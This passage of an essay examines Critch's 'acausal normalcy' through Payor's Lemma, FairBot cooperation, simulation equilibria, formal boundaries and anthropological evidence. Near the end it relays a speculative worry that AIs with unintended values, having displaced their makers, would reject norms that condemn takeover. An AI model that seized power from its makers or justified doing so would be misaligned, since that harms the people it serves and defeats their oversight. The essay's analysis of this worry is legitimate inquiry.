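| 1 | x → (□x → x) | True by logic alone | If everyone supports the rule, the group is reliable |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Line 1 and both rules | If the group can prove that everyone supports the rule, it can prove that it is reliable |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | If the group can prove that it is reliable, everyone supports the rule |
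| 4 | □x → x | Lines 2 and 3 | The group is reliable |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Line 4 and necessitation | The group can prove that it is reliable |
| 6 | x | Lines 5 and 3 | Everyone supports the rule |

A comment on *Comparing Payor and Löb* compares the assumption in line 3 to signing an assurance contract, in which people promise money to a project if enough others do. Signing is easier than donating unconditionally, and by the lemma, if everybody signs, the project gets its money.

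Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* turns the lemma into instructions for individual agents. Agents A, B and C each have their own proof system, which includes at least Peano arithmetic. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □ now mean "all three systems prove". Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E. If all three systems prove this, all three agents cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E. This is line 3 with E in place of x, and E follows. Critch says the whole argument takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

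For two players, Payor's idea suggests a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would imply the opponent's. *Is there only one FairBot?* points out that this condition is equivalent to FairBot's, so the agents behave the same way, but the proof is easier to follow. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* measures a proof's difficulty by how many layers of imagined situations it needs. The Payor version needs two, in which I imagine you imagining me, and the Löb version attempted there needed four.

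### From the lemma to norms

Critch says that reflection about norms can end "in exactly the same way" as the lemma. This is true if the group satisfies line 3 and its reflection follows the two rules. That is enough to refute the claim that such reflection must go on forever.

But the box stands for proof, whereas people like Ana and Ben, weighing a rule about promises, only ask whether the rule seems right when they think about it. For their thinking to satisfy distributivity, anyone who accepts both x and "if x, then y" must also accept y, which people often fail to do. For it to satisfy necessitation, every member of the group must recognise whatever a sound argument establishes about the group. A small class of logicians might meet both conditions. For civilisations that share no language, customs or history, the logical argument remains an analogy until someone shows that their reflection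 works this way.

The lemma also holds for any x, not just for a norm about consent. If x is "everyone wears a green hat on Tuesdays", a group that satisfies line 3 will provably wear green hats. The commenter who mentioned assurance contracts also warned that for a harmful x, acting on the belief that x will happen is a kind of fatalism, in which people bring about a disaster because they expect it. Members therefore have to judge a norm before they adopt the disposition in line 3.

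They must also be thinking about the same norm. *Comparing Payor and Löb* (November 2025) describes Critch's strategy as a fixed one for a known game, because it needs a definition of "cooperate" first. The post looks for a general procedure that would work across many kinds of decision, but doesn't confidently propose one. Isolated civilisations would have to settle on a common x before the proof could start, and the proof doesn't help them do that.

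Because x is the statement that everyone in the group supports the rule, line 3 may fail if one member lacks the disposition, and the lemma then gives no conclusion. Weakening x to "at least nine tenths of the group support the rule" avoids this problem. If nine tenths of the members will each support the rule on proof that □x → x, then line 3 holds and the same six-line proof works. But someone still has to establish that nine tenths of the members have this disposition, which logic alone can't do.

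Norms depend on refusals as well as support, as in Critch's embargoes, but provability logic handles refusals less well. For example, FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate. Proving that FairBot defects means proving that its search fails, which requires assuming that the proof system is consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove its own consistency. A comment on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* describes running into this problem in the same match.

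A reasoner who trusts her own proof system can get around the problem by adding the system's consistency as an extra axiom, but she may need the assumption again at deeper levels. A more prudent program, described in the same discussion, would cooperate only with opponents that reciprocate and would exploit those that cooperate unconditionally. Against FairBot, this program has to assume consistency inside its model of FairBot's reasoning as well as outside it, so agreement to cooperate is easier to derive than agreement about whom to shun.

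### Agents with limited resources

The proofs so far can be of any length. An agent that searches through all of them will never finish if there is nothing to find, so no physical computer could run it. Critch's 2019 paper in the Journal of Symbolic Logic extends the results to agents with a limit on the length of the proofs they consider. He measures length in characters rather than lines, because a single line can be too long to store.

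Let p(k) be a statement about a program with limit k, such as "FairBot with limit k cooperates with itself". Suppose the proof system proves that for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that p(k) is then provable for every k above some threshold, as long as f grows fast enough. For an efficient proof system, this means faster than the logarithm of k. The logarithm appears because a proof about a particular k must include k, and the number of digits in k grows logarithmically. A million, for example, takes only 20 binary digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit, and fits within it once k is large enough.

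Critch calls an agent fair if it will cooperate whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will, within a limit that is higher for opponents with longer code. Given some technical conditions on the proof system and on how the limit rises with code length, any two fair agents cooperate with each other once both their limits are high enough, even if their code and limits differ. This is the theorem's most useful contribution to Critch's picture, because strangers can cooperate by following a common principle without having agreed on a common program.

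By the theorem, a short enough proof exists, but agents must also find it. The reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* who worried about logarithmic spirals objected that proof search is intractable. This is plainly right for blind search. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But mathematicians and automated provers find proofs much longer than 100 characters without trying every string, and a civilisation that already knows Payor's Lemma only has to check that the lemma's assumption holds.

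Most of the difficulty is in that check. It takes only a few lines for FairBot because the program is so short. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about the output of an opponent like a large neural network. A civilisation's decisions would probably be even harder to reason about formally, unless it had built a simple, legible procedure for making them.

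### Strangers without source code

FairBot also needs to read its opponent's code, and distant civilisations have no way to send theirs. According to a comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a post from March 2026, this is the central problem. Two superintelligences might be able to model each other if each had a good enough description of the other, but neither has one. There are far more possible civilisations than atoms in the visible universe. Perhaps one in 10^100 of them would reward us for putting an apple in a certain spot, and as many others might want the spot kept clear. No civilisation could feasibly work out which group is larger.

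This objection applies equally to simulation, since nobody can run a program they don't have. It also weakens the case for trades more than the case for norms. Demands about apples may cancel out across the population, but if most civilisations favour a rule, no comparable group opposes it. As a reader of *Acausal normalcy* noted, evidential cooperation in large worlds doesn't need simulations either. It relies on correlations between similar reasoners instead of proofs about particular programs.

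Instead of reading other civilisations' code, a civilisation could assume that most of them are fair in Critch's sense and reason from there. Its conclusion would then be only as certain as that assumption, so it would need a version of the theorems that works with probabilities. Löb's theorem adapts badly to probabilities because it implies that a system can prove □x → x (if x is provable, then x is true) only if it can prove x, so trusting one's belief in x amounts to believing x. But a weather forecaster can be very confident that her forecasts are accurate and still think there is only a 5% chance of rain.

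*Comparing Payor and Löb* concludes that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is very fragile. For example, one participant might reason in Peano arithmetic and another in a slightly stronger system. This difference can determine whether they cooperate, even though it should hardly matter if both are confident that both systems are sound.

Payor's Lemma may do better because it rests on fewer assumptions. According to *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, the lemma's proof works in the weakest of the standard systems of this kind. It doesn't need the further rule used to prove Löb's theorem, that if x has a proof then □x has one too. The post also discusses a probabilistic version of the lemma, but in May 2026 the LessWrong page *Payor's Lemma* still described a generalisation that would let agents cooperate under uncertainty as a possibility.

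The reviewer who called proof search intractable also complained that nobody knows a natural way to extend these arguments far beyond FairBots in a prisoner's dilemma. Critch's theorems extend them to groups and to bounded agents, but the agents still only choose whether to cooperate in a game that someone has already specified. The reviewer does expect that superrationality can be justified mathematically, but by a different kind of argument.

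### Simulations that stop

Simulation is also easier to defend than the story of endlessly nested civilisations suggests. Cooper and colleagues start from a program that Oesterheld described in 2019. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies what the opponent does in the simulation.

When two such programs meet, the first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on. But each run has a chance ε of cooperating at once, so the chain eventually ends. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so they all cooperate. The average number of runs, including the original, is 1/ε. If ε is 0.05, that is 20 runs, and fewer than 1% of chains exceed 100.

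Nested simulation takes a finite amount of computation on average if A and B simulate each other only 95% of the time. If each does an amount a of its own thinking, its average total X satisfies X = a + 0.95X, so X = 20a. A civilisation might still be unwilling to do twenty times its own thinking.

The program is slightly exploitable. In the game with two buttons, an opponent that always defects gets $3 when the program cooperates blindly and $1 the rest of the time, or $1.10 on average. That is much less than the $2 the opponent would get by cooperating. But the program can deal with opponents too complicated to prove anything about, because it only has to run them.

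Simulation has problems with three or more players. A program that has to simulate two others starts 1.9 new simulations on average when ε is 0.05, and each of those starts 1.9 more. By the tenth generation there are about 600 on average, and the number keeps growing. A program could choose one player at random to simulate, but if it sees player 2 defect, it may not be able to tell whether player 2 is breaking the agreement or punishing player 3 for breaking it. Enforcing a norm requires distinguishing the two.

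Cooper and colleagues solve this with a list of random numbers between 0 and 1 that every program can read. Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. Three numbers come before the first one below 0.05, so the program may go three levels deep. It simulates all the players with one or more numbers removed from the front of the list. Their list might then begin 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, which lets them go at most two levels deep. A program whose list starts with a number below 0.05 acts without simulating anyone. No program can tell whether its list has been shortened, so it can't behave well in simulations and badly in reality.

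Cooper and colleagues prove that, with a shared list of random numbers, programs based on simulation can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player more than the others could limit it to. They also prove that these programs can't always reach all these outcomes without shared randomness. Isolated civilisations have no shared source of random numbers. They could all calculate the digits of π, but a program that knew the list in advance could check whether it had the whole list, and if it did, it would know it was not being simulated.

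The exception is when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The players' programs can then sustain such outcomes without shared randomness. Isolated civilisations may often have payoffs like this. For example, a civilisation that values happy animals can add up the happy animals in each region. So for such civilisations, not having each other's code is a bigger obstacle to simulation than the simulation never ending.

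A reader of Critch's essay argued that simulations need not be nested. Programmers often replace part of a program with a stub, which returns an answer without doing the work that would normally produce it. Similarly, when the simulated B needs a prediction of A's choice, A can supply the result of some other simulation instead of starting a new one inside B. In the simplest case, A could run B twice, once assuming that A cooperates and once assuming that A defects. If B cooperates in the first run and defects in the second, A has good reason to cooperate.

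Simulation with stubs is very close to Payor's idea. According to a comment beneath *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, that idea came from looking at the opponent's reasoning while assuming that whenever the opponent checks whether I cooperate, the answer is yes. Both methods break the loop at the same place, which makes Critch's contrast between reasoning and simulating less sharp. The lemma also guarantees that the assumption comes true. With a bare stub, A could learn that B would cooperate with a cooperative A, and then defect.

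The same reader also suggested that civilisations could combine simulations with reasoning to reduce the computing required. For example, if reasoning had narrowed B's likely policies to two, one simulation of the relevant part of B's government might show which policy B had. Civilisations could still run some simulations even if, as Critch claims, simulation is not the most efficient method.

### A coarse model of everyone

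A civilisation might not need to study any particular partner. The reader who compared this to predicting people with the concepts of "government" and "economy" suspected that the dealings among all civilisations have layers of structure, with recurring small patterns and stable large ones. A civilisation could work out the large patterns and act on them. Those patterns could give it a fair share of the information it would get from simulating everyone in full. It might even simulate the whole society of civilisations without the details of each member, instead of simulating a single trading partner.

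Critch gives an everyday example in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. Predicting a traffic jam on the Bay Bridge between San Francisco and Oakland is easier than predicting who will be in it. As with the larger groups trying to meet in Paris, individual quirks mostly cancel out.

But a forecast of traffic on the bridge works only if the commuters decide more or less independently, and a public holiday would keep most of them at home. Something may affect most civilisations in the same way, such as a mistake that nearly all of them make when they first build powerful AI. The traffic forecaster has also watched the bridge on many mornings, whereas nobody has yet observed a distant civilisation, so any forecast about them has to come from theory.

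The sceptic who thought that trade with arbitrary partners requires perfectly accurate simulations denied that useful patterns exist in general. The defender of coarse models conceded that the sceptic might be right, because some of the best arguments for such patterns come from the physics of this universe, and extending them to other universes is speculative. For example, temperature and pressure describe a gas well without tracking its molecules, but only because of how molecules behave. A universe with different laws might have no short description of anything that mattered to its inhabitants.

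The sceptic could be right about arbitrary partners even if coarse models work for a narrower group. Civilisations in regions with physics like ours may face similar problems of scarcity, distance and conflict, and could perhaps infer one another's norms from those problems. These norms would apply to civilisations somewhat like ours, and we could infer little from them about the rest.

Coarse models also don't deter free-riders. FairBot searches for a proof about the particular program it faces, so it defects against a program that defects. Giving civilisations the same incentive would require others to examine each one individually, by proof or simulation, which is the work coarse models were meant to avoid.

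## Why boundaries and consent?

Payor's Lemma applies to an arbitrary rule, such as one about green hats, as well as it does to a rule about consent, so Critch needs a separate reason to expect isolated civilisations to settle on consent. His reason comes from the *«Boundaries» Sequence*, a series of posts he began in 2022, before he wrote about acausal normalcy. He argues there that game theory lacks a necessary concept, the boundary between a living system and everything else.

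Critch introduces the idea through bargaining. Suppose two neighbours have to divide $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. Nash's method, which picks the split that maximizes the product of their gains, gives them $50 each. Now suppose the first neighbour can threaten, at no cost to himself, to burn down the second's $40 shed if the talks fail. The second neighbour's fallback is then a loss of $40, and the same method gives the first neighbour $70. Bargaining theory usually treats each side's fallback as fixed, but Critch points out that this holds only if something protects it, such as a norm against attacking people's homes. If such a norm protects both neighbours, they get $50 each again.

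### A cell and its surroundings

Critch gives a formal definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). It is easiest to follow with a single cell living in a pond. The cell's membrane separates the chemistry inside from the water outside. Some parts of the membrane, such as receptors, respond mainly to the water. Others, such as pumps, respond mainly to what the cell is doing. Critch divides the complete state of the world at each moment in this way:

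| Part | For a cell | For a household |
|---|---|---|
| Viscera (V) | The chemistry inside | The family and its belongings |
| Active boundary (A) | Pumps that push substances out | Whatever the family sends out through the door |
| Passive boundary (P) | Receptors | The doorbell and the letterbox |
| Environment (E) | The pond | The street and everything beyond it |

In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other groups of variables, so that once you know the blanket's state, looking at one group tells you nothing more about the other. Critch calls a boundary an approximate directed Markov blanket. It is directed because influence goes in through P and out through A, and approximate because real membranes leak.

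He measures inward leakage, which he calls infiltration, as the mutual information

Mut((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ),

combined over all time steps t by averaging or by taking the maximum. This is how much the present state of the pond would help someone predict the cell's next state if she already knew everything about the cell, including its receptors. Exfiltration is the equivalent measure for leaks from the inside out.

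Suppose a poison is in the pond half the time, and nothing about the cell reveals when. If the membrane keeps all of it out, infiltration is zero. If the poison always gets in when it is there, the cell's next state reveals whether it was there, so infiltration is 1 bit. If it gets in one time in ten, infiltration is about 0.05 bits. But if a receptor detects the poison and the cell reacts only to the receptor, infiltration is again zero, because the receptor's state was already known. The pond can therefore affect a cell with a perfect boundary, but only through the cell's senses.

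A boundary isn't enough to make something alive. As *understanding agency through markov blankets* points out, a rock has a reasonably clear boundary. Critch also requires the boundary and viscera to carry out a decision-making process that keeps them going. He represents this process as a decision rule that gives probabilities for the next V and A based on the present V, A and P. The decisions don't have to be clever, as long as the rule predicts them well. Because the rule ignores the environment, it can be perfectly accurate only if there is no infiltration. The system survives as long as the rule remains a good description of it.

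Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. Critch imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule intact, and Bailey opens its membrane by following that rule, then Alex has crossed Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex pierced the membrane first, it would bypass Bailey's rule and violate the boundary. This gives consent a meaning even for creatures that can't talk.

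The definition doesn't cover every norm on Critch's list. A lie reaches a person through her ears, which are part of her passive boundary, and she then decides what to do in her usual way, so a swindler who talks her out of her savings causes no infiltration. Unless the loss destroys her ability to keep making decisions, he doesn't seem to have violated her boundary in the formal sense. Critch's norm about putting true and helpful beliefs into other people's minds therefore needs further argument.

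### Persistence and salience

One of Critch's two main reasons for expecting boundaries to matter to very different minds is persistence. Systems that act to preserve themselves tend to last longer, so they become more common. They can last only if their surroundings don't break their boundaries too badly. Looking back in 2026, Critch said he had noticed that wherever agents persist, there are norms or tendencies to respect their boundaries, which he considered almost a tautology.

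The other reason is that boundaries are salient. They are defined only in terms of causes and information, so an observer could in principle find an alien organism's boundary without knowing what the organism likes. Critch expects preferences that can be stated in such widely understood terms to be easier to agree on than idiosyncratic ones.

These reasons help explain why he contrasts asking before entering a home with copying each season's fashions. A stranger can't work out this season's colours by reasoning, and a society can survive well without following fashion. It will have more trouble surviving if anyone may walk into any home and take what they find.

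But the fashion rule has a more general version, which is to copy the people around you. This is also easy to state in terms of information, since it means behaving so that an observer could predict your neighbours' behaviour from yours. It is useful too, because groups need shared languages and conventions. And a rule in favour of breaking into any system you can uses the same concepts as the rule against it. Salience could explain why every civilisation would think about boundaries, but not why they would respect boundaries rather than break them. Critch has to rely on persistence to explain that.

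### How much the mathematics supports

One reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* found it somewhat plausible, but far from clear, that boundaries play a key role in acausal norms, and complained that Critch had produced little compelling mathematics to support the idea. The complaint is fair when applied to the norm, though Critch does have a definition of boundaries and some small results, such as the link between an accurate decision rule and zero infiltration. He also hypothesises that standard ways of respecting boundaries tend to emerge in fairly arbitrary colonies of living systems. That would be a strong argument for the norm, but he labels it speculation and says he thinks there is a theorem to be found. Other writers still cited his definition in 2026, but Critch's own essay that year argues for shared norms in prose and doesn't supply the theorem.

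Researchers have also disagreed about whether Markov blankets can pick out agents. In 2023, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, published an objection that he credits to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose a map of causes has one variable for each place at each time. A cat is in the kitchen at noon. A minute later it will be in the garden if it hears a bird, and in the hall if it doesn't. A fixed set of variables that includes both the garden and the hall will include much that isn't part of the cat, while a set that omits either place will sometimes miss the cat. Someone could add a variable that follows the cat, but she would already have to have found the cat to do so, and wouldn't need a blanket to locate it.

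A commenter replied that a blanket doesn't have to be a fixed set of places. The temperature at the surface of the cat's skin is a valid variable even though the skin moves. Demski accepted that he had made an unnecessary assumption, and *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* records that he changed his view. Another commenter pointed out that Critch's boundary is a function of the whole state of the world, so it can already move with the cat.

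The replies preserve the blanket by allowing it to be any function of the world's state, but then it no longer inherits a direction of cause and effect from the underlying map. Critch needs that direction to distinguish sensing from acting. Demski has also said that he would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary" and sees no fundamental reason why there couldn't be one. A norm needs such a definition because it has to guide agents who don't yet know how their actions will turn out.

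Scott Garrabrant was much more enthusiastic, and called Critch's post his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in the past year. He agreed that an agent has to work to maintain its boundary, but doubted that the boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts. Some features may seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. Critch suggested assigning each feature to whichever side controls it more, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors.

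Another problem is that infiltration depends on which events tend to happen. The formula can give a score of zero to both a bank vault and an unlocked hut on an island that nobody visits, because neither has intruders, even though only the vault would keep a burglar out. One reader concluded that the definition should instead be based on interventions, meaning what would happen if someone tried to get in.

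According to *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), organisms continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so they don't have stable Markov blankets. Critch can partly accommodate this objection, since he requires the system to keep re-creating its boundary, not to keep the same molecules in place. But it is harder to say which boundaries count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on boundaries describes a deep controversy over whether they belong to the world or to the way our minds organise it. A tumour, for example, separates itself from surrounding tissue and keeps itself going, so a surgeon who removes it with the patient's consent respects one boundary and breaks another. Nearly everyone would side with the patient, but a definition based on causes and information doesn't explain why.

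### Surviving without being respected

If the cells in a pond double in number every day and predators then eat half of them, the population can last indefinitely even though half its members have their boundaries violated every day. A population's survival shows only that violations are rare enough not to wipe it out. They may be rare because others hold back, but shells, teeth, immune systems and distance can have the same effect, and many of these defences exist because others do attack.

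A sceptic who commented on *Acausal normalcy* argued that human boundaries hold because anyone who violates them faces an outcry and serious damage from the victims. On this view, a thief who could gain $100 leaves a house alone if he faces a 20% chance of a $600 fine, because the expected fine is $120. If the owner can't call the police or hit back, the thief has no such reason to stay out. Isolated civilisations can't punish each other, and the closest thing they have to a fine is an embargo.

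Critch's best human example is the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics that requires scientists to respect the autonomy of the people they study. He sees science as a kind of superhuman intelligence and admires the report as a clear account of how such an intelligence should treat individuals. But he also mentions that the report has legal force, so the example is inconclusive, since scientists' restraint may owe as much to the law as to the appeal of the principle.

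Everyone who hopes to survive wants their own boundaries respected, but that doesn't by itself give them a reason to respect anyone else's. A burglar, for example, may lock his own front door and still break into other people's houses. Evidential or updateless reasoning might give him a reason to respect their boundaries, but that reason would come from how he makes decisions, not from his having a boundary.

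Another commenter thought Critch was wrong to treat boundaries as the default. People who rely too heavily on boundaries can end up lonely, the commenter said, just as people who get too used to driving might never leave their cars and so lose the benefit of arriving anywhere. A baby starts life inside its mother and acquires boundaries over many years, and a dying person may gradually lose them. The commenter would start from the situation and the goal, then ask which boundaries would help. Beings that routinely merge and divide might find this approach more natural than a rule about asking permission, and they could still be good at surviving.

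### What human societies value

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, the anthropologists Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that every society will regard seven kinds of behaviour as good. One is respect for property, which they defined broadly enough to include not trespassing, not using things without permission, and respecting people's homes and personal space. This definition overlaps a good deal with Critch's norms.

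They used a sample of 60 societies from all over the world, chosen to limit the influence of shared history. For each society there were at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, and at least one trained ethnographer had stayed there for more than a year. Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. They found 1,426 that seemed relevant, and a third coder who didn't know the hypothesis then judged these independently. After resolving their disagreements, the coders had 962 observations of a society treating one of the seven behaviours as good or bad:

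| Behaviour | Judged good | Judged bad | Societies where judged good (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 1 | 54 |
| Helping kin | 214 | 0 | 47 |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 0 | 44 |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 0 | 43 |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 0 | 35 |
| Being brave | 101 | 0 | 32 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 0 | 9 |

The one exception came from the Chuuk of the Pacific, who admired open theft because it showed dominance and a lack of fear. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good. Ethnographers may not have written about property in the six societies with no observations on it, so those societies are not counterexamples.

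This is a good result for Critch, but the coding was generous. A bare mention of "property rights" counted as approval. The coders' guide described the relevant behaviour as not robbing "your group at least", so a society that praised raids on its neighbours could still count. Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies varied a lot in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. A rule against stealing slaves protects the owner's property by denying slaves any say over their own bodies.

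The study also doesn't show that people value boundaries more than conformity. Its category for helping one's group includes adopting local conventions, which is close to the general form of the fashion rule. In 44 societies, people approved of something in that category.

Comments published with the study discuss the body, a person's most obvious boundary. The psychologist Paul Bloom thought that hitting someone might be a more basic wrong than taking their possessions, and said that even the youngest babies researchers can test object to physical attacks. The study had no category for physical attacks, so it may have missed some of the best evidence for Critch's view. But Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban cited bans on selling kidneys, which stop a willing donor from selling to a willing buyer. They argued that the objection people can't give up is that the body is sacred. If they are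 right, some human norms about the body override consent.

A larger survey, *Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024), used a computer to count moral words in paragraphs about ethics from 256 societies. Its model predicted that 78% of the societies valued property. Word counts are a crude guide. In the original 60 societies, the model found fairness in 58%, whereas human readers had found it in 15%. The model was more accurate on property, which it found in 85% of those societies, compared with the readers' 90%.

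Alfano and colleagues also looked at some of the paragraphs and found several cases where people admired theft. Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle. On the Pacific island of Wogeo, relatives of young men who raided another village's gardens treated the raid as a good joke and proof of bravery. Among the Pashtun, adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and even from each other. The researchers interpret these cases as courage competing with respect for property. In the first two cases, the victims were outsiders, which matters for a norm that is supposed to protect strangers in other universes.

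Distance weakens moral judgement as well. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) interviewed 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and two Californian cities. They read out seven stories about serious wrongs, including a man who steals a stranger's money and a man who beats his wife. On average, about 95% of participants rated each act as bad or extremely bad. Participants then rated each act again as if it had happened long ago, or far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less harshly in both cases.

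Fessler and colleagues expected this because condemning a nearby wrong can improve a person's reputation and discourage attacks on her, whereas condemning a distant one achieves little. If that is the explanation, civilisations might care very little about violations they can never see. But the participants were judging other people's conduct, and might still have thought it wrong to rob a distant stranger themselves. Judging distant wrongs less harshly also doesn't mean they approved of them.

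All this evidence comes from one species. Suppose someone starts by giving equal weight to three possibilities: nearly all civilisations value boundaries, humans do but most others don't, or even human societies differ at random. The 60 societies practically rule out random differences. The other two possibilities predict the same result among humans, so the probability of each rises from one third to about one half. Surveying more human societies can't raise the probability that nearly all civilisations value boundaries above one half.

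Other animals are more informative. Curry and colleagues cite research showing that many species settle disputes by deferring to whoever had the resource first. Some of these species have nervous systems very unlike ours, so the habit doesn't depend on a human mind. The usual explanation is that both animals avoid a damaging fight. That could also apply to aliens who compete for food or territory, but not to civilisations that have no way of fighting each other.

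### Asking someone who can't answer

Under Critch's norm, civilisations with no causal contact should obtain consent "in some fashion" before invading each other's surroundings. He doesn't say how they could do this when no request or reply can reach the other side.

Doctors face a similar problem when a patient is unconscious. They can follow instructions she left, ask her family, or do what most patients would want. A distant civilisation has left no instructions that anyone else can read, and nobody can answer for it, so others can only predict what it would want. Suppose civilisation A correctly predicts that 70% of civilisations would welcome its music. If it makes the music appear in a thousand of them, about 300 will get something they would have refused. If it treats silence as refusal, it protects those 300 but deprives the other 700. A rule of asking first therefore needs a default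 for when nobody can answer. Refusal is the more natural default, since visitors don't usually walk in when nobody answers the door, but an emergency might justify an exception.

The problem looks easier because A has to rely on someone in civilisation B to build whatever it wants there. If B as a whole decides to build it, perhaps as part of a trade, B has consented. But a single laboratory that builds it secretly, hoping for a reward from A, is imposing on its neighbours, who can object or punish it in the ordinary way. A would need a policy of never rewarding builders who act without their neighbours' agreement. It could adopt this policy without knowing much about B, but it would need some view about who can agree on B's behalf, such as a government, a majority or every inhabitant.

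Critch's formal definition doesn't help here, because infiltration measures how the surroundings affect a system from one moment to the next. A's actions have no causal effect on B, so A can't cause infiltration however badly it behaves. A influences B through B's predictions about A, which B makes with its own mind.

Critch touches on this in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, when he discusses functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless choice. He says that an agent who follows this theory in effect draws her boundary around every place where her algorithm runs and counts them all as herself. The player with two buttons would then need no permission from her exact copy, because the copy is inside her boundary. But he adds that someone still has to decide when two algorithms are similar enough to count as one, which means drawing boundaries in an abstract space of algorithms instead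 of physical space. He doesn't draw them, so it remains unclear whether a civilisation that reasons almost as we do is part of us or a neighbour whose consent we need.

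## Would the norms protect the weak?

Even if Critch is right that isolated civilisations settle on respect for boundaries, humanity might gain nothing from it, because powerful civilisations could agree on how to treat one another without agreeing on how to treat anyone else. European states spent centuries signing treaties about one another's borders while seizing land from peoples who had no part in the treaties. Several of Critch's readers have raised this possibility since 2023, and he concedes some of their points.

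### A society of unintended AIs

Wei Dai's comment on *Acausal normalcy* raised the possibility that most members of the acausal economy are AIs with values nobody intended. That would weaken Critch's reassurance that species would never agree to rules against their own existence. By the same reasoning, an AI that came to power by displacing its makers has a motive to reject any rule that condemns doing so. If this has happened in ninety of a hundred civilisations, ninety members of the society start out with a reason to oppose the rule their makers most needed.

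These AIs could still agree about a lot. The case against stealing applies to any agent with plans and supplies, whatever it values, so they might carefully respect one another's boundaries. They might even condemn takeovers in general while treating their own as settled. But then an AI about to displace its makers could expect the same leniency once it had succeeded.

Another commenter granted that civilisations could work out such norms, but thought them irrelevant to humanity's present situation. The commenter compared us to explorers blundering into a jungle. Norms may keep the creatures that live there in balance with one another, but the newcomers have no place in that balance and get eaten. The commenter also used the norm of consent against us, arguing that by building language models we consent to whatever comes out of them, and that by failing to understand how they work inside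 we sign contracts without reading them.

In medicine, a patient's consent counts only if she understands what she is agreeing to. Critch's norm about giving people true and helpful beliefs suggests a similar requirement, but he doesn't say how much a civilisation has to understand before its consent counts. In his reply, he agreed that existing norms are unlikely to affect how our world settles down, since humans seem quite likely to destroy themselves with AI fairly soon. He pointed out that his essay had never offered acausal norms as a solution to that danger.

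### Power and restraint

A being that others could crush has a strong reason to want a norm of restraint, but one that knows nobody can match it probably has no interest in such a norm. A reader who had reached conclusions similar to Critch's through evidential cooperation in large worlds thought that interest in cooperating falls gradually as power increases. The effect is softened because even powerful beings are unsure how they rank, and because some beings will punish a wrong out of pride or honour even when doing so harms them. The reader saw no reason why these factors should exactly cancel the advantage of power, and concluded that a compromise would give more weight to the norms of the powerful, though a bit less than in proportion to their power.

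Even if a being's weight grows slightly less than in proportion to its power, powerful beings can still have far more say than weak ones. For example, if weight is power raised to the 0.9, a civilisation with a million times our power has about 250,000 times our say.

The reviewer who imagined a cosmic norm against logarithmic spirals similarly argued that agents with less to fear from others will be less persuaded by the usual argument for being nice, which is that others will then be nice to you. It is also unclear which others count. Humans may not be advanced enough, or our treatment of animals may already have condemned us as defectors whom everyone else is free to treat badly.

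These two possibilities are hard to reconcile. If the norms don't cover primitive beings, then humans have broken no rule by mistreating chickens. If mistreating chickens does count as defection, then the norms protect the weak, and we would lose that protection because of our conduct rather than our rank. The second possibility is more hopeful, since we can change how we treat animals much sooner than we can become a great power. However, Critch's norm that rules should be discoverable might excuse the spirals but not us, because people have argued about animal suffering for a very long time.

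The same worry came up in 2026 in the comments on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. One reader had considered what strategy they implicitly followed towards various beings, including grass, redwoods, ants, chickens, dogs and present-day language models. They could see why norms would arise between parties whose power differs by no more than a few factors of ten, and who can communicate or adjust to each other. They also found it somewhat compelling that one should respect the boundaries of things a little more or less agentic than oneself. But they wanted a stronger reason to think that this extends to grass, or that anything stops vastly powerful beings from flattening much weaker ones. They suspected that a being can't take part in acausal society unless it can model the acausal economy.

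Critch asked whether the reader meant that norms about boundaries don't apply to grass at all, or only that they apply less than to humans. He accepted the second claim but warned against rounding a small value down to zero, because the difference matters at large scales. The reader found this reasonably compelling. Someone else objected that if grass has any value, enough of it must outweigh a human. Critch asked why the value of additional grass couldn't diminish. If the first blade is worth a millionth of a human and each further blade is worth 0.01% less than the one before, no amount of grass is worth more than a hundredth of a human. The objector answered that philosophers had tried a similar principle on another puzzle about large populations, and that it doesn't work.

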